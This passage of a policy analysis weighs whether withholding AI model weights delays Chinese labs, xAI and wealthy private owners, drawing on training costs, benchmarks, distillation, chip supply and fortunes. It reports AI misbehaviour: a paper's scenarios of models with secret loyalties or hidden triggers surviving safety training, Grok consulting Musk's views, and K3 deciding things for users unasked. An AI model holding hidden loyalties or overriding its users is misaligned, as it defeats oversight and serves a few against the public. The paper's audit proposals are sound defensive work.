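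The headline figure of $5.6 million leaves out research and experiments, and DeepSeek did not actually rent the chips. It used 2,048 H800s for a little under two months. A cluster that size, with its data centre, would cost around $100 million at the New Carlisle ratio of $50,000 per chip. A newcomer with only $5.6 million would run out of money before starting the final run.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It made the model by training V3 further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The company later reported in *Nature* that this stage cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, in addition to the cost of V3. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

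Because the H800's links were slow, DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of every chip's circuitry for managing traffic between chips and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are also quicker to send. DeepSeek published these advances, so anyone can now use them.

China still trailed the frontier after R1, however. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's strongest model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of two months.

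CAISI based its estimate on a method that examiners use to score students. The method assumes that each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI fits both to thousands of results, which gives each model a single score. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On this scale, 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4's.

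The gap was much smaller on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. V4 correctly answered 90% of GPQA-Diamond's graduate science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the better one because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

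### What Moonshot built

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its predecessor, K2, had 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active. Moonshot says that changes to the design, training method and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability.

Part of that comes from using less of the model at once. K3 divides much of its knowledge among 896 "experts", small networks that specialise during training, and sends each token to only 16 of them. If a few experts got most of the tokens, the chips holding the others would sit idle, so Moonshot's engineers wrote a method that gives every chip the same amount of work.

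Moonshot also changed the attention mechanism. In a standard model, attention compares each new token with a stored record of every earlier one, so memory and computation grow with the length of the text. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that most of K3's attention layers instead keep a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers and update it as the text goes on. Old information fades from the table at a rate the model learns.

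This idea had a practical flaw in an earlier Moonshot model. The fastest way to compute it divides by the total fading so far, which can be close to zero, so the result could be too large for the 16-bit numbers that the chip's fastest circuits use. The engineers limited the fading to a factor of e⁻⁵ per token. This keeps the result over a block of 16 tokens below e⁸⁰, or about 5e34, which is under the number format's limit of about 3e38. In *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, Diogenes and Oratis credit this small change with a roughly tenfold gain in hardware utilization.

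A developer can't learn any of this by reading another model's answers. It takes people who understand chips, and Moonshot evidently has them. Moonshot writes in *Kimi K3* (2026) that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on such low-level code late in the project. That may partly explain how Moonshot could build K3 with about as many employees as the GPT-4 paper has contributors.

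### Hardware and cost

Moonshot probably did most of the training on Nvidia chips. Its published code for the new attention method uses Nvidia's programming library, and the launch post describes tests on the H200 and on the L20, a chip Nvidia made for China. One test also used a chip from an unnamed second vendor, so Moonshot can write code for non-Nvidia hardware.

A model's size gives a rough idea of its training cost, since pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table uses that figure as the low case for K3 and 40 trillion tokens as the high case, both of which are assumptions. The GPU rental costs for the Kimi models assume 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

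| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Rent for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | $5.6 million (DeepSeek's figure) |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | $5.6 million |
| Kimi K3, low case | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7e24 | $18 million |
| Kimi K3, high case | 104 billion | 40 trillion | 2.5e25 | $47 million |

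Pre-training K3 in 90 days would have taken between 4,200 and 10,800 H100-class chips. Training and experiments together would have cost between $80 million and $490 million, if Moonshot spends the same share of its computing on final runs as the companies examined earlier. Moonshot reportedly raised $500 million in a funding round at the end of 2025, so it could have afforded this.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which was a big part of the project. The model practised on tasks inside 51 million small virtual computers, which might have doubled the total compute or more. K3 came out a year after Grok 4 and still probably used a small fraction of its 5e26 FLOP. If methods improve about threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, ordinary progress explains only part of the difference. The rest must come from Moonshot's own efficiency, from wasteful training at xAI, or from something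 Moonshot got from American models.

### K3 on general tests

In its launch post, Moonshot compares K3 with the two strongest American models then on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and with the best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
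| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | not given |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1514 |

Moonshot reported these figures for its own model and chose the tests. In several tests, requests that Fable 5 refused went to an older Claude model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. But some of the comparison comes from outside Moonshot. Artificial Analysis produced the GDPval ratings, and K3 scored 67.3 on DeepSWE with the test's standard software, almost the same as Moonshot's figure.

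Moonshot concedes that K3 trails both American models overall and is noticeably less pleasant to use. It also warns that K3 sometimes makes decisions for the user without being asked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, nonetheless wrote that "frontier open-weight models are now real", according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

K3 rose quickly. Eight months earlier, CAISI (2025) had tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model and trailed older American models at coding and hacking.

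### K3 as a hacker

In a joint test by the British and American governments, however, Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes along the way. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%.

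At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, which is usually the goal. K3 never reached this stage in 41 attempts, while the best American models reached it 20 times on average.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the best models, so it can break into a small, badly defended network by itself.

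The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so the comparison measured the models' abilities rather than what customers can do with them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Why the gap depends on the test

K3 trailed narrowly on most general tests and badly on hacking. Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models always lag further in cyber skills than in general ones.

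| Model | Released | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | far behind in cyber, ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months behind in cyber |

The lags for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched it overall to an American model from December 2025 and in cyber skills, where it lagged less, to one from February 2026. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025, which narrowed to four to seven months with GLM-5.2.

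Part of the reason is that easy test questions bunch the best models near the top, so a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores. A long attack magnifies differences that hardly show on a test, because every step has to work. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 98% of the time finishes about half its attacks, while one that succeeds 95% of the time finishes about a fifth.

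Each company's choice of what to train also matters. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai attributed the gain to more reinforcement learning, not special training in hacking, and said GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at carrying out a full attack.

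K3's poor result in July is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do by September. According to a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, an American AI company reported that month that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April.

Attackers may not need a frontier model. The committees' chairmen write that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in September and October reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

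### Did they copy American models?

American companies say that Chinese developers caught up by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

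The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee went further in November. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". SCSP, a Washington think tank, had already reached that view in October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), as had Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, a response to K3 published within weeks of its launch.

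The House committees had better evidence about who uses Chinese models than about how Chinese companies train them. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), all potential customers for such models. For evidence of distillation, the committees relied on federal investigations and on American AI companies, which know what their logs contain but compete with the companies they accuse.

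Distillation fairly clearly happened, but how much it contributed depends on the amount of data. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges come to 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that went into K2 and too little to pre-train a model on. Lambert argued in February, well before K3, that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have made almost no difference to its models.

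But a small amount of text can matter a lot in post-training, where the model learns to plan long tasks, use tools and recover from mistakes. Good examples of these skills are scarce and expensive to write, but a frontier model produces them cheaply. American models can also grade a weaker model's attempts. A few billion well-chosen tokens could save a company months of trial and error.

K3's post-training shows that a developer can get some of the benefits of distilling American models without using them. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, each for one kind of task and level of effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Distillation from American models also cannot explain K3's attention method or its balancing of experts. Most likely, American outputs made K3 somewhat better and let Moonshot finish it somewhat sooner, but Moonshot would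 have built a strong model without them.

If that is wrong and most Chinese progress came from distillation, withholding weights still doesn't stop the copying, which needs only the answers that companies sell. The companies defend against it by finding and closing suspicious accounts, which they can do only because the model stays on their servers. With the weights, a copier would have no account to lose and no limit on how much text to generate. It could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches a student model far more than the chosen word alone. So the more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the more damaging it would be to publish the weights.

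### Chips from abroad

Chinese developers have had access to more American chips than the export controls suggest. According to TechSpot, the Singapore company Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to large Chinese technology companies. At $50,000 per chip, each billion dollars buys 20,000 chips, nearly twice as many as K3's pre-training needed to finish in 90 days under the high estimate. There is no public evidence that Moonshot was a customer.

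Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on to China as well. Smuggling has been a large business for years. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the only evidence is court cases, online advertisements and traders' boasts. At the median, one year's smuggling would supply enough chips for a Grok 4-sized run, if one organisation owned them all and could connect them.

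This explanation is the most favourable to American policy. If Chinese companies needed American chips to catch up, the United States can slow them by closing the routes, and a model whose weights stay private would then remain ahead for longer. The November rule is meant to close them. Its limit of about 760 H100s would have covered the cluster behind DeepSeek V3, which was nearly three times that size. A company could still rent below the limit from several data centres, but it would have to train across them and deal with the communication problems of decentralised training.

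### Chips from China

Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it is slower and in short supply. The shortage is mainly due to export controls on chipmaking machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China, so Chinese factories use older machines that need more steps and produce more defective chips.

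Software has been an obstacle too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend to run the finished model. K3's dependence on Nvidia's programming library suggests that training still relied largely on Nvidia a year later.

Domestic chips therefore explain little of the catch-up so far, but they matter more for the future because the US government cannot withhold them. If Huawei's chips become good and plentiful enough for training, export controls will stop slowing Chinese developers, and American companies that withhold their model weights will protect only the lead they gain from their own research.

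Z.ai shows that a company can already do a lot with little legal access to American hardware. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to it without a licence. Z.ai has since published the most capable open-weight hacking model that American government testers have found.

### What the shortage cost

The strongest argument against calling the export controls a failure is that they were meant to leave China short of computing power, which it is, rather than to stop it from training a good model.

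Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked the chips to serve them. Turning subscribers away means less income and less information about how people use the model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. MiniMax and Z.ai each had less than a twentieth of OpenAI's budget for research computing. A smaller budget allows fewer experiments, so a company has to guess more often about what will work at full size.

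The shortage also shows in the size of the models. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, released seven months apart, took almost the same amount of computing to pre-train, around 3e24 FLOP. Grok 4, released in the same month as K2, used more than 150 times as much. Chinese developers spent those years improving post-training, which needs fewer chips, while their base models hardly grew until K3 in 2026.

However, China's lag has not grown. CAISI finds that the American frontier has tended to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, and UK AISI's cyber figures show that the gap narrowed. If a chip shortage were crippling Chinese labs, the American lead should have widened, since American computing power grows fivefold a year.

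Companies that follow others need less computing because they know which ideas worked, so a company with far fewer chips can stay a constant distance behind even if it can't overtake. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, since they have excellent engineers, plenty of electricity and rich parent companies, but nobody can measure this. The period since 2022 is weak evidence of what strict controls would do, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for all but the last few weeks of it.

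The chip shortage makes private weights more valuable. If an American company published its best weights, Chinese developers would get the result of computing that the controls deny them, and could run and adapt the model on hardware they already own. Chip controls delay these developers only while the best American weights stay private.

It may also push Chinese companies to publish their own models, because a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting others run its model on their own chips. Those others include American cloud companies, which can buy as many chips as they like. The House committees see publication as a deliberate state strategy to make the world depend on Chinese AI, which is compatible with the commercial motive. They also note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

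### China against the four tests

China has enough money to train a frontier model. Moonshot could pay for K3 from one funding round, and Alibaba, one of its investors, announced in early 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Matching Anthropic's spending of close to $40 billion a year would strain any single Chinese company but would barely strain the Chinese state.

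China also has the skilled people it needs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have each trained large models from scratch several times, and some of their methods are ahead of what American companies have published. They have enough time too, since no police force or foreign air force is going to interrupt a training run in China.

Chips are the only test in doubt. Chinese companies had enough to train K3, but a training run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly the compute used for the newest American models, would need about 150,000 H100s for 8.6 months. No single Chinese laboratory is known to have that many, though the country as a whole almost certainly does. Beijing could order its companies to pool their chips, which would halt much of their other work, and it might do so if it feared falling far behind.

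China has already trained near-frontier models without American weights, though it relied heavily on American chips and to some extent on the outputs of American models. Withholding weights delays its government and leading companies by months. They could not shorten that delay much by doing more of what they do now, but they could eliminate it by stealing the weights. Chinese intelligence services belong to RAND's highest category of attacker.

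## xAI and other private firms with very rich owners

Private investors paid for the largest training run with a published compute estimate. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to start, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP to train. That is more than a hundred times what Sber probably used for GigaChat 4, which came out 16 months later. xAI is an example of what a very rich owner can build, and its inclusion here does not imply that Musk or any other owner intends harm.

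### From founding to Grok 4

Musk began by recruiting eleven co-founders, several of whom came from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web (2026). xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. It then raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it as debt) and $20 billion in January 2026.

Much of the money went on a data centre in Memphis called Colossus. Its first cluster took 122 days to build inside an old factory, according to SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The first cluster at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days. The prospectus gives about two years as the usual time for a new 100-megawatt data centre. *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an investor research note from Sacra, puts the first cluster at the original Colossus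 at 100,000 GPUs. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates for the whole Memphis campus in September 2026: 670,000 chips, 1.29 gigawatts and $48.7 billion of capital.

Grok 4 itself was cheap by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, about half the $940 million that the cost formula gives for the same number of FLOP. The formula gives a higher cost because it assumes that each chip reached 30% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's figures imply 57%. That rate is more plausible if xAI did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI took its inputs largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so either cost figure could be well off.

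The run cost $490 million, less than 4% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's prospectus gives for capital spending on AI in 2025. The AI business, which includes the social network X, also made an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year. Anyone copying xAI would need to budget for sums like these, which far exceed the price of the run.

### The merger and the models since

By early 2026 xAI was struggling to pay for itself. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla, Musk's car company, had also invested $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took over xAI on 2 February. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of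 the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and now calls the AI business SpaceXAI.

The merger gave the AI business much more money to spend. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $16.4 billion between July and September 2026 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), more than in all of 2025. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites analysts who expect the company's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028.

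The models have stayed close to the best. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gave its August model 61 points on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) followed in September with these scores, among others:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software projects) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
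| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-hour command-line work) | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

SpaceXAI chose the tests, and SpaceX has acquired Cursor, which makes CursorBench. But the table shows Grok 4.7 well behind Fable 5.1 on command-line work, so SpaceXAI did not leave out every weak result.

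*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Musk had promised to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. In early December it was still unreleased, and Grok 4.8 was in testing. Asked in November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no, but he thought Grok 5 would, perhaps in two or three months.

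### What the money did not buy

Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but Transformer reported that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". The company lacked the tricks that other laboratories had found through years of experiments. Sacra ranks xAI second among AI laboratories in the computing it owns, behind Google, but fifth in how many people and companies have adopted its models.

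xAI had also lost all eleven of its co-founders other than Musk by the end of March. One of them, Jimmy Ba, reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models. Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that departures had stalled the company's biggest AI project. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers have left since the merger, including some the company dismissed.

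Grok 4.6 and 4.7 came out after nearly all of this, so a company that keeps its code, data and cluster can evidently lose most of its senior people and stay within months of the frontier. The losses probably slowed xAI down, though. 凤凰网 reports that engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training software from scratch, with help from people who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets.

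SpaceX has also rented out a large share of its chips. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic can use about 325,000 GPUs, nearly half the number on the campus, for $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029. According to the prospectus, enough chips remain for Grok. Still, if SpaceX had thought the rented chips would put it clearly in the lead, it would have had a strong reason to keep them.

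### Meta and three start-ups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, resembles xAI in that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes, but it has far more income. In January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year, mostly for AI. But Llama 4, the model it released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4 and ranked close behind the leading models. Meta had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a lack of chips had not held it back.

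Some start-ups raised billions of dollars before releasing a frontier model. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. It had no product and said it would not sell one until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in July 2025. Its first product, released that October, was a service for fine-tuning open-weight models that other companies had trained. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded, had already released a coding tool when it raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an American open-weight model at the frontier.

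None of the three is among the five leading developers whose computing Epoch AI tracks. Their founders are as good as any in the field, and the money they raised would have covered renting the computing for a final training run of Grok 4's size, but not the experiments, which bring the total to at least $4.1 billion. Moonshot, with about 300 people, got closer to the frontier on less money, but it was following others and aiming for a smaller model. Outsiders also know very little about Safe Superintelligence, because it sells nothing and so gives them no model to test.

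xAI is therefore the only newcomer of the four to have reached the frontier. It had several times as much money as any of the start-ups, and it hired a strong team at the outset, which is the part Meta had to buy later at a much higher price.

### How many fortunes are large enough

In March 2025 Forbes magazine counted 3,028 billionaires with $16.1 trillion between them, an average of $5.3 billion. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, so the number of people with more than x billion dollars is about

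3,028 × x^(−α)

For a power law that starts at $1 billion, the average is $α/(α−1) billion, so an average of $5.3 billion gives an α of about 1.23. The formula predicts ten people above $100 billion, but Forbes counted fifteen, so it is a little low at the very top.

The table applies it to three projects. One column assumes that the owner spends their whole fortune, and the other assumes a fifth, which is closer to what people do. Most of these fortunes are shares in a company, and an owner who sells too many loses control of the company and drives down the share price.

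| Project | Cost | People able to pay with everything | With a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of Grok 4's size on rented chips | $0.5–0.9 billion | about 3,000 | 450–1,000 |
| The same, with experiments | $4.1–9.8 billion | 180–530 | 25–75 |
| Three years at Anthropic's current spending | $120 billion | about 8 | 1 |

So several dozen people could pay for one serious attempt without much effect on their lives, but hardly anyone could pay to stay at the frontier. Families that pooled their money would add a few more candidates. Three heirs to the Walmart fortune, for example, each had more than $100 billion in 2025. Prices have also changed since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times what GPT-4 did, and the largest fortunes have grown quickly too.

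Musk is the only person in the bottom right corner. At the offer price of $135, the SpaceX shares he held in June were worth about $640 billion, excluding those tied to performance targets. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the sale could make him the world's first trillionaire. But he can't sell any of those shares until 2027, according to Gerut, and xAI got most of its money from investors and lenders. A rich owner's reputation may be worth more to an AI company than the owner's cash, because it persuades others to fund it. The table therefore understates how many people could start a company like xAI with other people's money and overstates how many could do it alone.

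### Why some analysts worry about owners

Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. The paper considers systems that are better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and well beyond what any company sells today.

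They describe three ways in which such systems would help a small group. First, an AI workforce could replace people who might refuse to take part, and its makers could build it to obey one leader. Second, a model could have a secret loyalty, behaving normally while serving one person's interests. If a government or an army adopted that model, or if it helped to train its own successors, the loyalty would spread. Third, a few people could use the strongest systems to plan and hack before anyone else had anything comparable. *AI-enabled coups*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the paper, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen even in established democracies.

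The argument is stronger for an owner than for a hired chief executive, whom a board can dismiss. Musk has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX. He can choose and remove most of its directors, and the company intends to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. SpaceX also launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions that the United States flew in 2025, and X and Grok together reach about 550 million people a month. These facts don't show that Musk intends to seize a government, and most people in strong positions never try to.

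Two incidents with Grok show on a small scale how a company can tilt a model. In May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee had changed the model's instructions without permission, and the company began publishing the instructions. In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had worked out on its own whose views to consult, and changed the instructions again. Users caught both problems within days, and neither was a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues fear. But an outsider could not have told from the answers alone whether anyone had intended them.

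*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, considers governments the most likely attackers and ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out. It still calls for particular scrutiny of executives, who could face unusual temptation if their company suddenly pulled far ahead.

A secret loyalty would also be hard to instil, because developers still have trouble getting models to follow even their published rules. The loyalty would have to stay hidden through every test and appear when wanted. But every improvement in making models do what their developers intend would also help a developer with bad intentions.

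### What stands in an owner's way

Private owners, unlike North Korea's leaders, are subject to laws. Police can arrest them and courts can seize their companies. Several countries blocked Grok in early 2026 because it produced sexualised fake images of women, and AFP's *xAI sees key staff exits, Musk promises moon factories* (2026) reported scrutiny in multiple countries. Regulators could act because anyone could see the images, but they would have nothing to respond to if a model had a hidden loyalty that nobody had used yet.

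Boards are a weak check where the founder controls the votes, and may not be much stronger elsewhere. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had more power than the directors in that dispute. Employees can also refuse an instruction or tell a journalist about it, and it would be hard to train a secret loyalty into a model without several of them noticing.

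The main dispute is whether that protection will last. xAI kept going after every co-founder left, and the less a company needs its people, the less their refusal can hinder it. If AI systems come to do most of the research, an owner might need only two or three engineers to keep quiet. Readers who expect this within a few years will find Davidson and colleagues persuasive, while those who expect people to remain essential will think ordinary office politics solves most of the problem.

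Nvidia could stop selling chips to an owner who alarmed the US government, and the chips already installed would be out of date within a few years. SpaceX is trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia through Terafab, a plan to make chips with Tesla and Intel, though by June the partners had not agreed on any specific project. An owner with a disloyal model would also face several other companies with models as good or better, at least until one company gets far ahead.

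Colossus is too large to hide, and securities law required SpaceX to disclose its AI spending and its contract with Anthropic. Outsiders therefore know a lot about the chips but almost nothing about what the company trains its models to do.

### Measures that reach an owner

Withholding weights does very little to stop an owner like Musk, who already has a model near the frontier and would gain a few months at most by copying a rival's weights. Arguably, withholding even makes it easier for such an owner to seize power, because it leaves the strongest systems with a handful of companies, while publishing weights would spread the power around. But publishing would also give the weights to gangs and armed groups that have no other way to get them, and an owner trying to seize power with hundreds of thousands of chips could still run far more copies of the same model than anyone else.

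To address the problem of exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues instead recommend sharing access with several parties, who can include government testers and outside researchers. This does not require handing over the weights. They propose audits to guard against secret loyalties, and they want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules on misuse because of the risk from obedient AI workforces. They ask governments to increase oversight of frontier projects, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that those systems don't all run on one company's model.

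Audits will be difficult. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a hidden trigger in a model could survive standard safety training, so an auditor who only questions the finished model may miss it. The auditor also needs the training data and a record of who changed what. A founder who controls the board can refuse an audit, so a law or a customer too important to lose has to require it. SpaceX sells Grok to government agencies, and those agencies could make an audit a condition of the contract.

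### The four tests for a private owner

xAI passed on money, though mostly with other people's. A few dozen individuals could pay for a model of Grok 4's size, including the experiments, with a fifth of their fortunes. Staying at the frontier costs more than almost any private fortune can bear without investors or a profitable company behind it.

xAI could get the chips it needed because Nvidia was free to sell to it. Any American company with enough money can join the queue to buy them, but a rich owner in a country under export controls could not.

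Staffing was xAI's weakest point. It hired an excellent team but lost the founders, and it has stayed near the frontier without leading it. The three start-ups had the people but too little money, and Meta spent a year and a great deal of money fixing a team that had fallen behind. A billionaire starting now would have to outbid all of them for the same few hundred researchers.

xAI had a working cluster in four months, faster than every estimate, and no government was trying to stop it. A private owner in the United States can therefore train a frontier model, and two firms that are each controlled by one person, SpaceX and Meta, already train models at or near the frontier. At least several hundred people could train a modest model with one dangerous skill, but they, like the gangs, would be better off downloading a free model.

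## How long withholding weights delays each actor

Sects, armed groups and gangs cannot train a frontier model today, and Russia and North Korea lack the chips. But chips get cheaper and methods improve, so any of them could eventually train a model as good as the best one of December 2026. Better models will exist by then, though an actor who wants one particular dangerous skill may not care. Withholding weights delays such an actor, and the length of the delay depends mostly on whether anyone else publishes an equal model first.

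### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out how AI abilities spread from rich developers to poorer ones. A developer spends i dollars on computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into a model that performs at some level:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

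Both functions improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given sum buys a better model each year (the performance effect).

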